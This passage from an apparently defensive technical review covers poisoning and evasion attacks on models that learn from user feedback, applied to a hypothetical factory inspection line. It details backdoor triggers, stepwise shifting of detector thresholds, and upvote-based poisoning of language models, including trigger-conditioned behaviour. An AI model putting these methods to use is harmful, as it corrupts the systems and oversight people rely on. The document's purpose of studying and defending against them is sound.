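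The cold room was still a useful signal because it didn't come from the app. Seven participants relied on it for open poisoning, and some also did for concealed poisoning. The buzzing helped less and was no use in four of the ten households. On the bracket line, the nearest equivalent to the cold room is the bracket itself, because an operator holding it can check the photograph against it. An operator who works only from the screen has to rely on the camera.

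### Noticing an attack without recognising it

The researchers gave residents a troubleshooting guide on their phones to help them tell the attacks apart. They kept it separate from Squid because an attacker who controlled Squid could also have tampered with a guide inside it. The guide asked four or five questions about what Squid was showing, gave a diagnosis, and played a one-minute video about what to do.

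The guide worked for open poisoning, which residents had seen in training. For the other attacks, most residents answered as if they were facing open poisoning again, so the guide gave them the wrong advice. The identification rates of 45% and 10% appear to count missed attacks as failures. If so, households correctly identified only two of the eight evasion attacks they noticed.

A reset removes poisoning, but during an evasion attack it only deletes what the model has learned about the household and leaves the false price in place. The right response to an evasion attack was to switch Squid to manual control until the prices recovered. According to the discussion in Vasalou and colleagues, none of the households that registered an evasion attack did this.

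In a third of the attacks, and at least once in every household, residents reset the profile before consulting the guide. They did so because a reset took one click while they were cooking, working or ill, and because it relieved their anxiety. Nearly everyone watched the guide's video only once, after the first attack, so they never learned that other kinds of attack needed a different response.

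It therefore seems unwise to ask operators on the bracket line to decide whether an attack is poisoning or evasion. They could report that something looks wrong, include the bracket and the photograph, and leave the diagnosis to someone with access to the model and the full log. The Squid results suggest that trained people can report problems reasonably well, at least when the effect is large and lasting.

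### Which explanations people used

Squid was an unusually favourable case for explanations because its model had one input and two parameters, and the app could show all of it. The app had a plain-language event log, a line chart of temperature against price, and a gauge of the household's price sensitivity. Residents could also open an overlay with four interactive charts to step through their past adjustments and see how each had changed the model.

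After the first three weeks, residents ranked six parts of the app from 1 (least used) to 6 (most used). The overlay had the lowest average, 1.5, and the log had the second lowest, 2.2. During the attacks, the log became one of the most used parts of the app, while use of the overlay stayed low. These rankings come from interviews because the researchers had accidentally mixed their own page visits into the usage records.

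Several participants said that the overlay took too much effort. One objected to having "four graphs for a radiator". The shaded confidence regions, which showed how uncertain the model was, confused people most. Two participants mistook the region on one chart for a comfort zone, the range of temperatures they would find acceptable.

People checked the log for adjustments that nobody in the household had made. This works very well against open poisoning, and they only had to remember their own actions, not understand the model. Several residents did only this and paid little attention to the entries about what the model was doing. To notice concealed poisoning, they needed some other sign, such as the gauge or the cold.

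A factory could check for stolen logins with little effort by showing each operator, at the end of a shift, the corrections entered under their name and asking whether they recognise them. If an operator remembers entering five corrections but sees thirty, someone else has probably used their login. The check wouldn't catch an operator who is the attacker, and it only works if the attacker can't edit the log used for the display.

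### When normal behaviour looks like an attack

The price-sensitivity gauge caused the most trouble. It had four blue-green segments for typical values and a red one at each end. Residents learned in training to check it, and some came to treat red as proof of an attack. One household concluded that it had been attacked even though the temperature and everything else looked fine.

Under the published formula for the gauge, one ordinary heating adjustment can turn it red. The upper red segment begins where the slope, ignoring its sign, exceeds (b − 12.2)/35. For the default model, that limit is 0.28 and the slope is already 0.245. If a resident then turns the heating down to 17°C once, at a price of 12.5p, b falls to 21.75, which lowers the limit to 0.273, and the slope steepens to 0.283. The gauge that residents saw may have differed somewhat from this formula, since Vasalou and colleagues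 describe the default sensitivity as moderate and the formula puts it close to the limit. But three participants reported that their normal heating habits turned the gauge red, and two of them sometimes used it as their main way to detect attacks.

Another resident checked the line chart, expecting poisoning to flatten the line or make it slope upwards. In the worked example, poisoning makes the line fall three times as steeply. Starting from the default model, false adjustments at a single price flatten the line only if that price is below 3p. This check would therefore have missed a typical attack, so the household must have detected attacks from other signs.

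The same chart prevented a false alarm. A resident suspected an attack after finding a target of 15°C, which was lower than anyone in the household would have chosen. The chart showed that the model would choose 15°C at about 30p, so the resident dropped the suspicion. This was correct, because the default model gives 14.7°C at that price. However, the same reasoning led other people to excuse the evasion attacks. An explanation of how the model turns inputs into outputs can rule out a corrupted model, but someone has to check the inputs separately.

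A fixed warning zone works badly when users differ. The gauge would have been more informative if it had compared each household with its own past. This is a reason to show the operator on the bracket line how today's heatmaps differ from last month's on similar parts, rather than use a universal "suspicious" colour.

### Why some people gave up

Every reset returned a profile to the default model, so the household had to teach it again. Eight of the ten households didn't do this consistently. Some hadn't realised they needed to, and others found the default good enough. As a result, they didn't know how their model normally behaved, which made the next attack harder to recognise and false suspicions more likely.

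Four of the six attacks on each household called for a reset, but households made about six resets on average. One participant described losing motivation: "I gave up, because what's the point". The reasons were the effort of retraining and the expectation of another attack.

This probably also explains why manual adjustments fell during the attacks, as the previous section described. People who expect the system to discard their corrections will make fewer of them. If a factory rolls its model back after every alarm, its operators could come to expect the same, and the factory could lose the feedback it needs to detect attacks. Keeping a copy of the honest corrections and restoring them after a rollback would help, because operators wouldn't have to enter them twice.

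### Other tests of people as detectors

*User experiences with simulated cyber-physical attacks on smart home IoT* (Huijts, Haans and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in which nine Dutch and seven British households, 31 people in all, received smart devices that the researchers then attacked. As the study went on, participants noticed more attacks and could state rules for recognising them, but they still couldn't identify the attacks or tell them apart well. The attacks weren't aimed at a learning model, so the study provides little evidence about poisoning, but it suggests that the gap between noticing and identifying attacks isn't unique to Squid. The paper recommends combining user training with automatic intrusion detection.

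Neither study shows what explanations contribute, because neither had a comparison group that faced the same attacks without them. Squid's residents had the log, the gauge, the cold and the buzzing at once, so the effect of each can't be separated.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of explanations, although it involves no attacker. The researchers trained an image classifier on a biased set of husky and wolf pictures, so that it learned to rely on a misleading cue. Participants studied pictures alongside the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on new pictures. Some saw explanations while learning and others saw none. Another group saw uninformative explanations, to check whether just having something extra to look at made people pay more attention. The classifier got half of the examples wrong, so participants could not do well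 simply by knowing what a wolf looks like.

The uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting what the classifier would do than having no explanation. This is relevant to poisoning because a classifier with a misleading cue resembles one with a backdoor, and an operator would have to do something close to predicting where it will go wrong. If poisoning or a poor explanation method makes the heatmaps meaningless, operators may understand the model less well than if they saw only its verdict. Adding heatmaps to an inspection screen can therefore do harm, so a company should test whether its operators predict the model's mistakes better with heatmaps than without them.

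Many user studies don't measure whether people notice attacks. For the 2024 master's thesis *Analysing Model Attacks in Machine Learning Pipeline*, Elemosho built a dashboard that uses SHAP and LIME to display attacks on a model. In the thesis's user studies, short explanations increased engagement, satisfaction and trust compared with no explanation, and longer ones added little. These results don't indicate whether anyone would catch an attack, and more trust could even make people less likely to question a tampered output.

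*When AI Persuades* (2026) treats users' trust as the target of attack. Its experiment pairs correct answers with valid explanations and wrong answers with persuasive ones built from the same template, and it counts high trust in a wrong answer as a success for the attacker. This measures how well users notice attacks better than satisfaction does. A factory could use the same measure by mixing known wrong verdicts into an operator training session and recording how many the operators accept, with and without heatmaps.

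### What helped inspectors at Philips

The closest factory evidence comes from the shaver experiments, which used real product photographs but included no attacks. Rožanec and colleagues built an application that simulated manual inspection of printed logos. It showed a good logo, the logo under inspection, and a hint about where a defect might be.

The best hint for inspectors checking logos was the most similar picture already labelled, shown with its label. It cut missed defects by more than 80% and doubled the F1 score, which combines the precision of the labels with the share of defects found, but labelling took 30% longer. The experiments were long and only a few people took part, so these figures could change a good deal with other inspectors.

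Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, argue that people and machines should work together to detect poisoning and evasion promptly. They rate machines as fully prone to fraud and adversarial attacks and humans as only partly prone. But they list fatigue and distraction as human weaknesses and credit only machines with endurance and consistent decisions. A factory that relies on inspectors to notice attacks should therefore check whether their accuracy falls during a shift and, if it does, schedule the most careful checks early.

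For detecting attacks, the source of a hint matters as much as how well it works. Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from the classifier, so whoever poisons the classifier also changes the hint. The software finds the similar picture with a structural similarity index, a formula that compares two images directly, so even a badly poisoned classifier would not affect which picture it chooses. If the model passes a cracked bracket and the inspector sees it next to an almost identical one labelled "cracked", the inspector has a good reason to object.

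That protection disappears if the attacker has changed the labels in the archive. The inspector would see a cracked bracket next to a similar one labelled "good", and the hint that most improved honest labelling would point to the attacker's label. Taking the comparison pictures only from a small set of verified examples, like the golden dataset that *SecMLOps* recommends, would prevent this. But a small set would contain fewer close matches, and the shaver experiments don't show how much of the benefit would remain.

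## Screening user feedback before the model learns from it

Engineers on the bracket line retrain the model once a month, so they have time to check the operators' corrections before the model learns from them. In the most direct test of such a check, Bugeja and Persson trained programs to find false reports in the log of the university room they studied. The best, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), was 98% accurate.

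### One error in 43 records

The log held 600 records for November 2021, some from the real room and the rest from a simulator. People reported whether the room was silent or held a meeting or a gathering. Bugeja and Persson altered some of these reports to imitate label flipping, until 35% of the training data was poisoned. They then trained five common classifiers to separate anomalous records from normal ones.

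| Classifier | AUC | Accuracy | Correct out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 49% | 21 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.91 | 86% | 37 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 70% | 30 |
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 49% | 21 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 98% | 42 |

The paper doesn't give the counts in the last column, but it prints the accuracies to six decimal places, and all five are multiples of 1/43. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing. That would be 120 of the 600 records, but no count out of 120 produces these accuracies. They had removed sensor readings beforehand, which may explain the smaller number. The F1 scores imply that about half of the 43 records were anomalous. (A test set of 86 would also fit, with two errors instead of one.)

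On 43 records, 98% accuracy means one error, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 99.6%. The false alarm rate is even less certain. If the one error was a missed attack, all 21 or 22 normal records passed, but with so few records, the true false alarm rate could still be 12%. In the earlier example with 9,950 honest corrections, that rate would produce almost 1,200 false alarms.

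The decision tree's scores also look wrong. Its AUC of 0.976 is exactly what a tree with one error would get, but its accuracy corresponds to 22 errors. The two figures may have come from different sets of predictions.

The main weakness is how the researchers defined an anomaly, and a larger test wouldn't fix it. Their two rules, described earlier, used only the hour and the sender, and the classifiers received both as inputs. The random forest therefore only had to learn a rule that its developers had already written. Bugeja and Persson concede that simple programming rules could have caught these anomalies, but argue that machine learning will help where rules are hard to write and with new kinds of attack. However, they trained and tested the classifiers on the same kind of labelled anomaly. They also didn't say whether removing the flagged reports made the room software more accurate.

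Checking who entered a correction and when is still useful. On the bracket line, a rule that holds back corrections entered while their supposed author is off shift would take almost no effort and would catch someone carelessly using a stolen login. Detecting false labels that an authorized worker enters during their own shift requires examining the labels.

### Dropping labels that look out of place

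One way to screen feedback is to check whether an example resembles others with the same label. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, divide a set of trusted examples by label and compute an outlier score for each, such as the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. They then set a limit that the scores of, for instance, 99% of the trusted examples fall within. They score each new example against the trusted ones that share its label, and drop it if its score exceeds the limit.

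Suppose the filter compares brackets only by the length of the longest dark line on the metal. Engineers have verified five good brackets, with lines of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 mm. The largest distance between any of these and its nearest neighbour is 0.3 mm, so that becomes the limit. If someone labels a bracket with a 9 mm crack as good, it lies 8.2 mm from the nearest verified good bracket, and the filter drops the label. A false "good" label on a 1 mm hairline crack gets through, because the distance is only 0.2 mm. The filter also drops an honest operator's "good" label on a sound bracket whose new coating has a harmless 4 mm seam, so the model doesn't learn about the new coating.

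The 2018 experiments used linear classifiers and a few hundred training examples. Poisoned examples equal to 20% of the training set raised the error rate on spam from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the filter brought it back to about 11.4%. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filter reduced it to about 7%. The attacker could invent whole examples and chose them to do as much damage as possible, without trying to make them look normal. As a result, the poisoned examples were far from all the genuine data, where a distance check easily finds them.

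Label flips were harder to catch because the examples were genuine. When Paudice and colleagues flipped 20% of the spam labels at random, the error rate was 18.0% without the filter and 14.9% with it, so the filter undid less than half of the damage. This weakness matters for the bracket line, where a person with a stolen login can change labels but can't fabricate photographs.

The filter hardly affected accuracy when there was no attack; for instance, the error on digits rose from 3.7% to 3.9%. But average error on ordinary test data is a poor measure of the filter's effect on rare cases such as the coating seam, where a factory most needs its operators' corrections. The method also needs a lot of trusted data, as much as the training set in these experiments. An attacker who poisons the trusted data also poisons the filter.

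### Looking for marked pictures

A backdoor that uses a visible cue leaves that cue in the training pictures, so a program can search for it without using the labels. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) did this for poisoned pictures meant to mislead systems that recognise military vehicles. It used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, which works well for familiar scenes but badly for strange patterns.

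Their program measures the reconstruction error in every 25-by-25-pixel square of a picture and keeps the highest value. It flags the picture if that value is unusually high compared with clean pictures. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a public collection of everyday photographs and needed only 99 clean vehicle pictures to set the baseline for the military data.

The AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 on three picture collections for a coloured patch the same size as the squares. Half of the test pictures carried a patch, a far larger share than a factory would expect. Smaller patches mostly went undetected. On the everyday photographs, the AUC fell to 0.53 for a 15-pixel-wide patch and to 0.50, the level of guessing, for a 10-pixel one. If a 200 mm bracket filled the 320-pixel width of such a picture, a 10-pixel patch would correspond to a paint dot about 6 mm across. Using 10-pixel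 squares raised the AUC for the smallest patch only to 0.63.

Liezenga and colleagues also tried four anomaly detectors designed for industrial inspection, including PatchCore, the memory-bank method described earlier. PatchCore and two others scored about 0.5 on the everyday photographs, and the fourth scored 0.64. The researchers suspect that PatchCore's memory bank can't represent such varied scenes, since the method was built for similar objects on plain backgrounds. Photographs of brackets fit that description, so PatchCore might detect a blue dot in them, but the study didn't test this.

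With 20% of the vehicle pictures poisoned, the attack fooled the newer of two recognition models at most 10% of the time. At 40%, it worked about half the time at best, but the model made so many mistakes on clean pictures that its owners would probably have noticed. A patch detector is more useful against subtler backdoors, and *AutoDetect* provides no evidence about those.

On the bracket line, this kind of check would miss every plain label flip, because the picture is unchanged. It would also flag honest corrections on brackets with chalk marks, stickers or oil stains, but these are easy to recognise, so an engineer could clear them quickly.

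### When the filter learns from what it admits

Any filter that compares new data with old data needs updating as the plant changes. If the software updates the filter with data the filter has just admitted, an attacker can move the limit a little at a time. In the example with dark lines, suppose every admitted bracket joins the verified ones. An attacker labels a bracket with a 1.1 mm crack as good, then one with a 1.4 mm crack, and so on in steps of 0.3 mm. The 28th false label can go to a bracket with a 9 mm crack, which the original filter would have rejected.

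*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) demonstrated the same kind of attack on data from a small research water treatment plant in Singapore. The detector was an autoencoder that predicted sensor readings and raised an alarm when the real readings stayed too far from the predictions. Operators regularly retrain such a detector, using only data that raised no alarm. The attacker controls one water-level sensor and wants it to report, for example, an almost empty tank while the tank overflows.

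The simpler of the two methods moves the faked readings halfway towards the false values the attacker ultimately wants. If that would raise an alarm, it takes a smaller step. Otherwise it adds the faked readings to the retraining data and continues from there. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when readings deviate by more than 0.2 and adapts fully at each retraining, and the attacker needs a deviation of 1.0. Five steps of 0.19 are enough, because they shift the detector by 0.95 and the remaining 0.05 is too small to raise an alarm. If the alarm limit is 0.1, the attacker needs ten steps of 0.09.

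Kravchik and colleagues took seven attacks from the plant's records and tried to hide them from the detector. When the detector looked at two consecutive readings at a time, the simple method hid all seven, using 1 to 11 stretches of faked data. When it looked at 10 to 30 readings, six attacks still succeeded but needed up to 39 stretches, and the seventh failed.

Kravchik and colleagues also tested three defences:

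- Lowering the alarm limit forced the attacker to take more steps and blocked some attacks. On this plant's data, the limit could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- Looking at longer sequences also slowed the attacker. The F1 score for detecting ordinary attacks fell slightly, from 0.85 to between 0.82 and 0.83.
- Running a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector side by side worked best in a test on artificial signals. For the larger of two attacks, the attacker needed 8 stretches against one detector, 5 against the other and 62 against both.

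The attacker in this study knew everything about the detector, including when it would be retrained. The researchers simulated the attacks on recorded data, so no one knows how the method would perform in a running plant. There, ordinary changes could undo slow poisoning, and operators might notice it. The feedback was sensor data rather than human corrections, though both enter the model through retraining.

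On the bracket line, a correction shouldn't become part of the filter's reference just because the filter let it through. An engineer should first check the bracket itself. The reference will then lag behind legitimate changes, such as a new coating, and the filter will hold back many good corrections for a while.

### Correcting labels by nearest neighbours

Software can change a suspicious example's label instead of dropping the example. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) compare each training example with its k nearest neighbours, whatever their labels. If a large enough share of the neighbours have the same label, they give the example that label.

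Suppose k is 5 and the required share is 80%. Someone labels a cracked bracket as good, but four of the five most similar brackets are labeled "cracked". The software changes the false label to "cracked", and the model can still learn from the photograph.

Relabelling worked well in 2018 tests against the optimised flips described earlier, which multiplied error rates by up to six. With 20% of labels flipped, it kept the error near normal on breast cancer and spam data and only slightly above normal on digits. When there was no attack, relabelling slightly increased the error. The tests used a linear classifier and only 100 training examples, plus 100 trusted examples for choosing k.

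The attacker chose the most harmful label flips one at a time, and many of the flipped examples ended up surrounded by honest ones. A group of false labels on similar parts is a harder problem, which Paudice and colleagues left to future work. For example, if an attacker labels five of six almost identical cracked brackets as "good", the honestly labelled bracket then has five nearest neighbours labelled "good", so the software changes its label to "good" as well. Each of the five false labels survives because four of its five nearest neighbours are also labelled "good", so all six brackets end up with false labels.

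Relabelling would probably help a backdoor in the same way if the software's similarity measure gives weight to the blue dot, because dotted brackets would then be each other's neighbours. If the measure ignores the dot, relabelling could remove the backdoor, since the neighbours would be ordinary cracked brackets with correct labels.

Relabelling also does more damage to honest but unusual feedback than filtering does. Suppose a new kind of crack is so fine that the cracked brackets look almost like good ones. The first operator who spots it labels a bracket as cracked, and the software changes the label to "good" because the bracket's neighbours are good. The model then learns the opposite of what the operator tried to teach it. A safer design would use the neighbours only to flag the label, then have a person inspect the bracket and decide.

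### Testing what a batch does to the model

Engineers can also measure how a batch of corrections affects the model instead of inspecting the corrections. They train one model with the batch and another without it, then compare the two on verified examples held out of both training sets. They reject the batch if the model trained with it performs worse.

Blaine Nelson and colleagues proposed an early version in 2008 to protect spam filters. It tested the effect of each training example separately. Paudice and colleagues point out that this requires retraining for every example, which takes a great deal of computation. With small datasets, the method can also overfit, keeping or discarding examples because of chance effects. On the bracket line, testing all the corrections from one shift or account together would be more practical.

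This test catches clumsy label flipping well, but only if the engineers check each class separately. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 held-out photographs show cracked brackets, and a poisoned batch makes the model miss ten cracks it used to catch. Overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, which the engineers could easily mistake for noise, while the crack detection rate falls by 50 points. A held-out set with several hundred cracked brackets would make the change even clearer.

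This test also needs a fixed early model for comparison. If engineers compare each model only with last month's and accept a half-point loss each time, the model can lose six points in a year. A backdoor passes the test if the held-out photographs don't contain its cue.

How much honest feedback the test rejects depends on how old the held-out data is. If all the held-out photographs predate the new coating, corrections that teach the model about the coating can't improve the score and may lower it. The company would then reject corrections it needs. Adding some verified photographs of the new coating to the held-out data before the test would prevent this.

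### Clean data can activate a poisoned batch

A batch that does no harm by itself can still create a backdoor later. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small classifier for handwritten digits. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch in the corner and labelled them all 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch.

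After training, the researchers put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model mistook only 9.8% of them for a 7. The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, kept the poisoned pictures the same, and trained again. The model now mistook 60.5% of the patched test pictures for a 7, but still almost never made this mistake without the patch.

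Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model, adapted here to brackets. Suppose a model has two weights that push its verdict towards "good", one for a crack and one for a blue dot. Every bracket in the poisoned batch has both a crack and a dot and is labelled "good", which counts as 1, so training only requires the two weights to add up to 1. Models usually also have a penalty on large weights, which here splits the total evenly, 0.5 and 0.5. Then clean brackets arrive with a crack, no dot and the label "cracked", which counts as 0. They push the weight for the crack to 0, so the weight for the dot has to rise to 1 to fit the false labels.

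The effect also appeared in language models. The researchers told one model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. A second copy of the model trained on these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, but not to prompts that mentioned other names.

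An engineer who trains a copy of the bracket model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears only when the batch is combined with the honest data. Engineers have to test the full mixture that the company intends to train on, and repeat the test when that mixture changes. Even with the full mixture, they need test photographs that contain the cue. Since no one knows the cue in advance, engineers might also check the finished model for changes in its explanations.

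These results also cast doubt on whether a large volume of honest feedback will dilute an attack, though the evidence is mixed. Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated clean data weakened the effect, and that the attack needed some minimum number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a backdoor that makes a language model more favourable to Catholicism when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. For that backdoor, the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of examples, since 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 and 6,000. But other experiments have found that the absolute number matters more. A company can't rely on the size of its feedback archive for protection until it knows which pattern its own model follows.

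### Splitting the data among several models

Another defence limits the influence of poisoned examples that get through screening. Engineers divide the training data among several models, train them separately and combine their predictions by vote. Software can assign each example to one model using a hash, a number that depends only on the photograph. Each false label on that photograph then affects only one model.

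Suppose 15 models vote on a cracked bracket, 12 for "cracked" and 3 for "good". To reverse the verdict, an attacker has to change five votes. Each false correction can change at most one vote, so four can't reverse it, whatever they contain. This mathematical guarantee is weak here because, by the earlier calculation, an attacker could add 13 false overrides in a single shift without crossing the control limit. Stronger guarantees need many more models, in some cases over 1,000, which leaves each model with little data to learn from.

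In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by flipping between 2% and 11% of labels in two datasets and measuring recall, the share of the target class that a model still finds. On the larger dataset, splitting the data by hash improved average recall by 1.4 percentage points over a single model.

They also tried dividing the data differently. Their software scores how suspicious each example looks, partly from its neighbours' labels, and sends all the suspicious ones to the same model, which has only one vote however badly it performs. This raised the average improvement to 2.0 points. The researchers set the suspicion thresholds separately for each of the two attacks, which a factory couldn't do without knowing the attack.

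Ensembles can also reduce recall. When 5% or less of the labels were flipped, the versions that used suspicion scores had slightly lower recall on average than a single model. On the smaller dataset, splitting the data reduced recall more than the poisoning did. Even when Bena and colleagues gave the software perfect knowledge of which labels were false, the ensemble's recall was only 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a single undefended model.

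The method keeps every correction, but honest, unusual ones may still have no effect. If operators find 20 examples of a new defect and the hash spreads them among 15 models, most models get only one or two. If the software flags all 20 as suspicious, one model learns the defect and the other 14 outvote it.

### Poisoning through ratings

In the attacks discussed so far, the attacker could enter labels. A company might try to avoid poisoning by letting users only approve or reject the model's outputs, as many chatbots do. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* gives some support for this approach.

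The 2025 review describes how Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr corrupted the part of a language model's training that learns from human preferences. They needed so much poisoned data that the attack may be impractical.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an easier attack, in which the attacker can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. The coin flip gets the model to produce the false statement, so the attacker has something to upvote. It also makes the votes more effective, because training on them changes a model most when both answers are about equally likely.

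The researchers used this method to teach a language model with 7 billion parameters about invented animals, false financial news and insecure programming habits. A few hundred such interactions were enough to change its answers to ordinary questions. They also tested what an attacker could do by writing directly into the training data. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so engineers who looked only at that score would have approved the update.

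In that experiment 10% of the training data was poisoned, which is a large share for one user of a popular chatbot to supply, but not for one operator on a small production line. Hillel and colleagues show that limiting users to votes doesn't make their feedback safe. Capping the share of each month's training data that can come from one account would at least force an attacker to use several accounts.

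Users can also teach a model bad behaviour without planning an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which someone praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. The praise was presumably sincere, so a search for dishonest ratings wouldn't have found it. A factory has the same problem if operators approve doubtful brackets because they are behind on their quota.

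*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees for models that keep learning from such data, and these guarantees hold even if the attacker adapts. The paper applies them to a linear model that uses people's ratings to learn how helpful an answer is. This model is much simpler than a neural network for inspecting parts.

### Judging the people who send feedback

The company can also give more weight to operators who have been right more often. Suppose operator A has matched the verified answer 95% of the time, and operators B and C have each matched it 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the operator's past accuracy. That gives A a weight of 2.94 and the other two 0.85 each. When A calls a bracket cracked and the others call it good, "cracked" wins by 2.94 to 1.70.

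This works against careless operators and new accounts that send false labels from the start. It works badly against stolen logins, because someone who steals A's login can outvote two honest colleagues with a single false label.

Spammers exploited trusted accounts in this way more than a decade ago. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes how they used bots to control large numbers of compromised webmail accounts. The bots voted "not spam" on incoming spam, so the filters treated it as legitimate and the spammers could keep sending from the same addresses for longer. This "vote gaming attack", as the paper calls it, is one of the few documented cases of attackers corrupting a working system through its feedback buttons. Undated slides from Yahoo list "gaming issues" as a problem with users' spam reports and say that reputation can only be as good as the system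 that establishes identity.

A factory has an advantage here, because its accounts belong to known employees and an attacker can't create thousands of new ones. But it also has few people whose feedback can be compared. If only two people work the night shift and both are part of the attack, their labels will agree perfectly. A patient insider can also work alone by building up a good record first. Someone who gives 500 honest labels and then 10 false ones is still 98% accurate.

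Scoring operators by how often they agree with colleagues can also penalize the best inspector. Someone who sees hairline cracks that everyone else misses will often disagree with the majority, and the software will learn to ignore their feedback. Scoring operators on planted brackets with known defects is fairer because the right answer doesn't depend on what colleagues think. This still won't expose the operator behind the blue-dot attack, who can label every planted bracket correctly and lie only about the dotted ones.

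## Finding a poisoned model through changes in its explanations

Suppose false labels on dotted brackets get past every filter, and the next bracket model learns the blue-dot backdoor. Routine accuracy checks won't reveal it, but the model's explanations might, since they are supposed to show what the model relies on.

### Why accuracy can stay the same

Shakhovska and colleagues prove the point about accuracy with a simple construction. They copy a model that adds up weighted features and give the copy a large weight on a feature that is zero in every test example. The two models give identical outputs on the test set, so their accuracy is identical, as is any other figure computed from inputs, labels and predictions. In a numerical check, both models were 82% accurate, but the copy's accuracy fell to 41% when the dormant feature became active.

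A blue dot is a dormant feature if no test photograph contains one. In a model this simple, an engineer could find the problem by reading the weights. A neural network has no single weight for blue dots, so engineers have to compare attributions, which depend on the photographs the engineers use.

### Measuring explanation drift

Explanation drift is a change over time in which features a model relies on, measured on comparable inputs. Engineers can measure it in four steps:

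1. Choose a reference set of verified photographs and keep it fixed.
2. Compute the attributions for every photograph with a trusted early model, drop the plus and minus signs, and average them for each feature. The resulting list of averages, a, is the model's profile.
3. Compute the same profile, b, for each new version of the model.
4. Compute the distance between the two profiles.

A common choice is the cosine distance, which Shakhovska and colleagues also use:

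S = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 0 when the features have the same relative importance in both models and 1 when the models rely on entirely different features.

In the following example, the reference set holds 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show good brackets with a blue mark. The attributions apply to the model's raw score, before the software converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

| | Trusted model | Ordinary retraining | Poisoned model |
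|---|---|---|---|
| Dark line | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Glare | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Hole position | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Blue mark | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Distance from trusted model | 0 | 0.003 | 0.056 |

For the poisoned model, the products of the paired attributions add up to 2.545, and the two profiles have lengths of 1.610 and 1.674:

S = 1 − 2.545 / (1.610 × 1.674) = 0.056

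Accuracy stays level because all the marked brackets are good. The poisoned model correctly passes them, but partly because of the mark. If none of the reference photographs had a mark, the blue-mark row would be zero for every model. The poisoned model's distance would then be below 0.0001, and it would look closer to the trusted model than a model retrained on clean data does.

Engineers can't include every possible cue, but they could paste dots, stickers and strips of tape onto copies of reference photographs. They should use photographs of cracked brackets as well as good ones. If adding a dot changes the model's output from "reject" to "good", engineers can tell that something is wrong without looking at attributions.

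### Setting the alarm threshold

Retraining changes attributions even without an attack. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the five most important features in 190 pairs of retrained versions for each type of model. The overlap, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree-based models but 0.38 for a basic neural network, whose versions typically shared two or three of their top five features. If a bracket model varies that much, its alarm threshold will have to be high, and a weak attack could stay below it.

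The threshold should therefore come from the company's own model. Engineers could train 19 models on verified data, with a new random seed and a fresh sample of the data each time, and use the largest distance from the trusted model as the threshold. If the next unpoisoned model varies in the same way, it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding that threshold, or about one false alarm every 20 months with monthly retraining. If the largest of the 19 distances were 0.02, the poisoned model in the example would trigger an alarm.

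Several precautions reduce the noise:

- Every model needs the same reference photographs. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order across retrainings when each model had its own split of training and test data. When 50 models shared one split, the figure was 23%.
- The explanation method's settings should also stay fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that common versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so two runs can disagree about the same model and input. Running the explainer several times on the trusted model shows how much of the distance comes from this. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) keeps the explainer, background data and preprocessing the same, and explains the same 200 borderline patients for every model fitted to a given data split.
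- A new type of model needs a new baseline. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes how tree-based and linear models can make the same predictions but give different attributions.
- For photographs, attributions summed over regions may be steadier than single pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) found that correlations between region scores remained fairly stable across training seeds. If the blue dot appears in a different place on each bracket, however, its attribution will be spread thinly over many regions.

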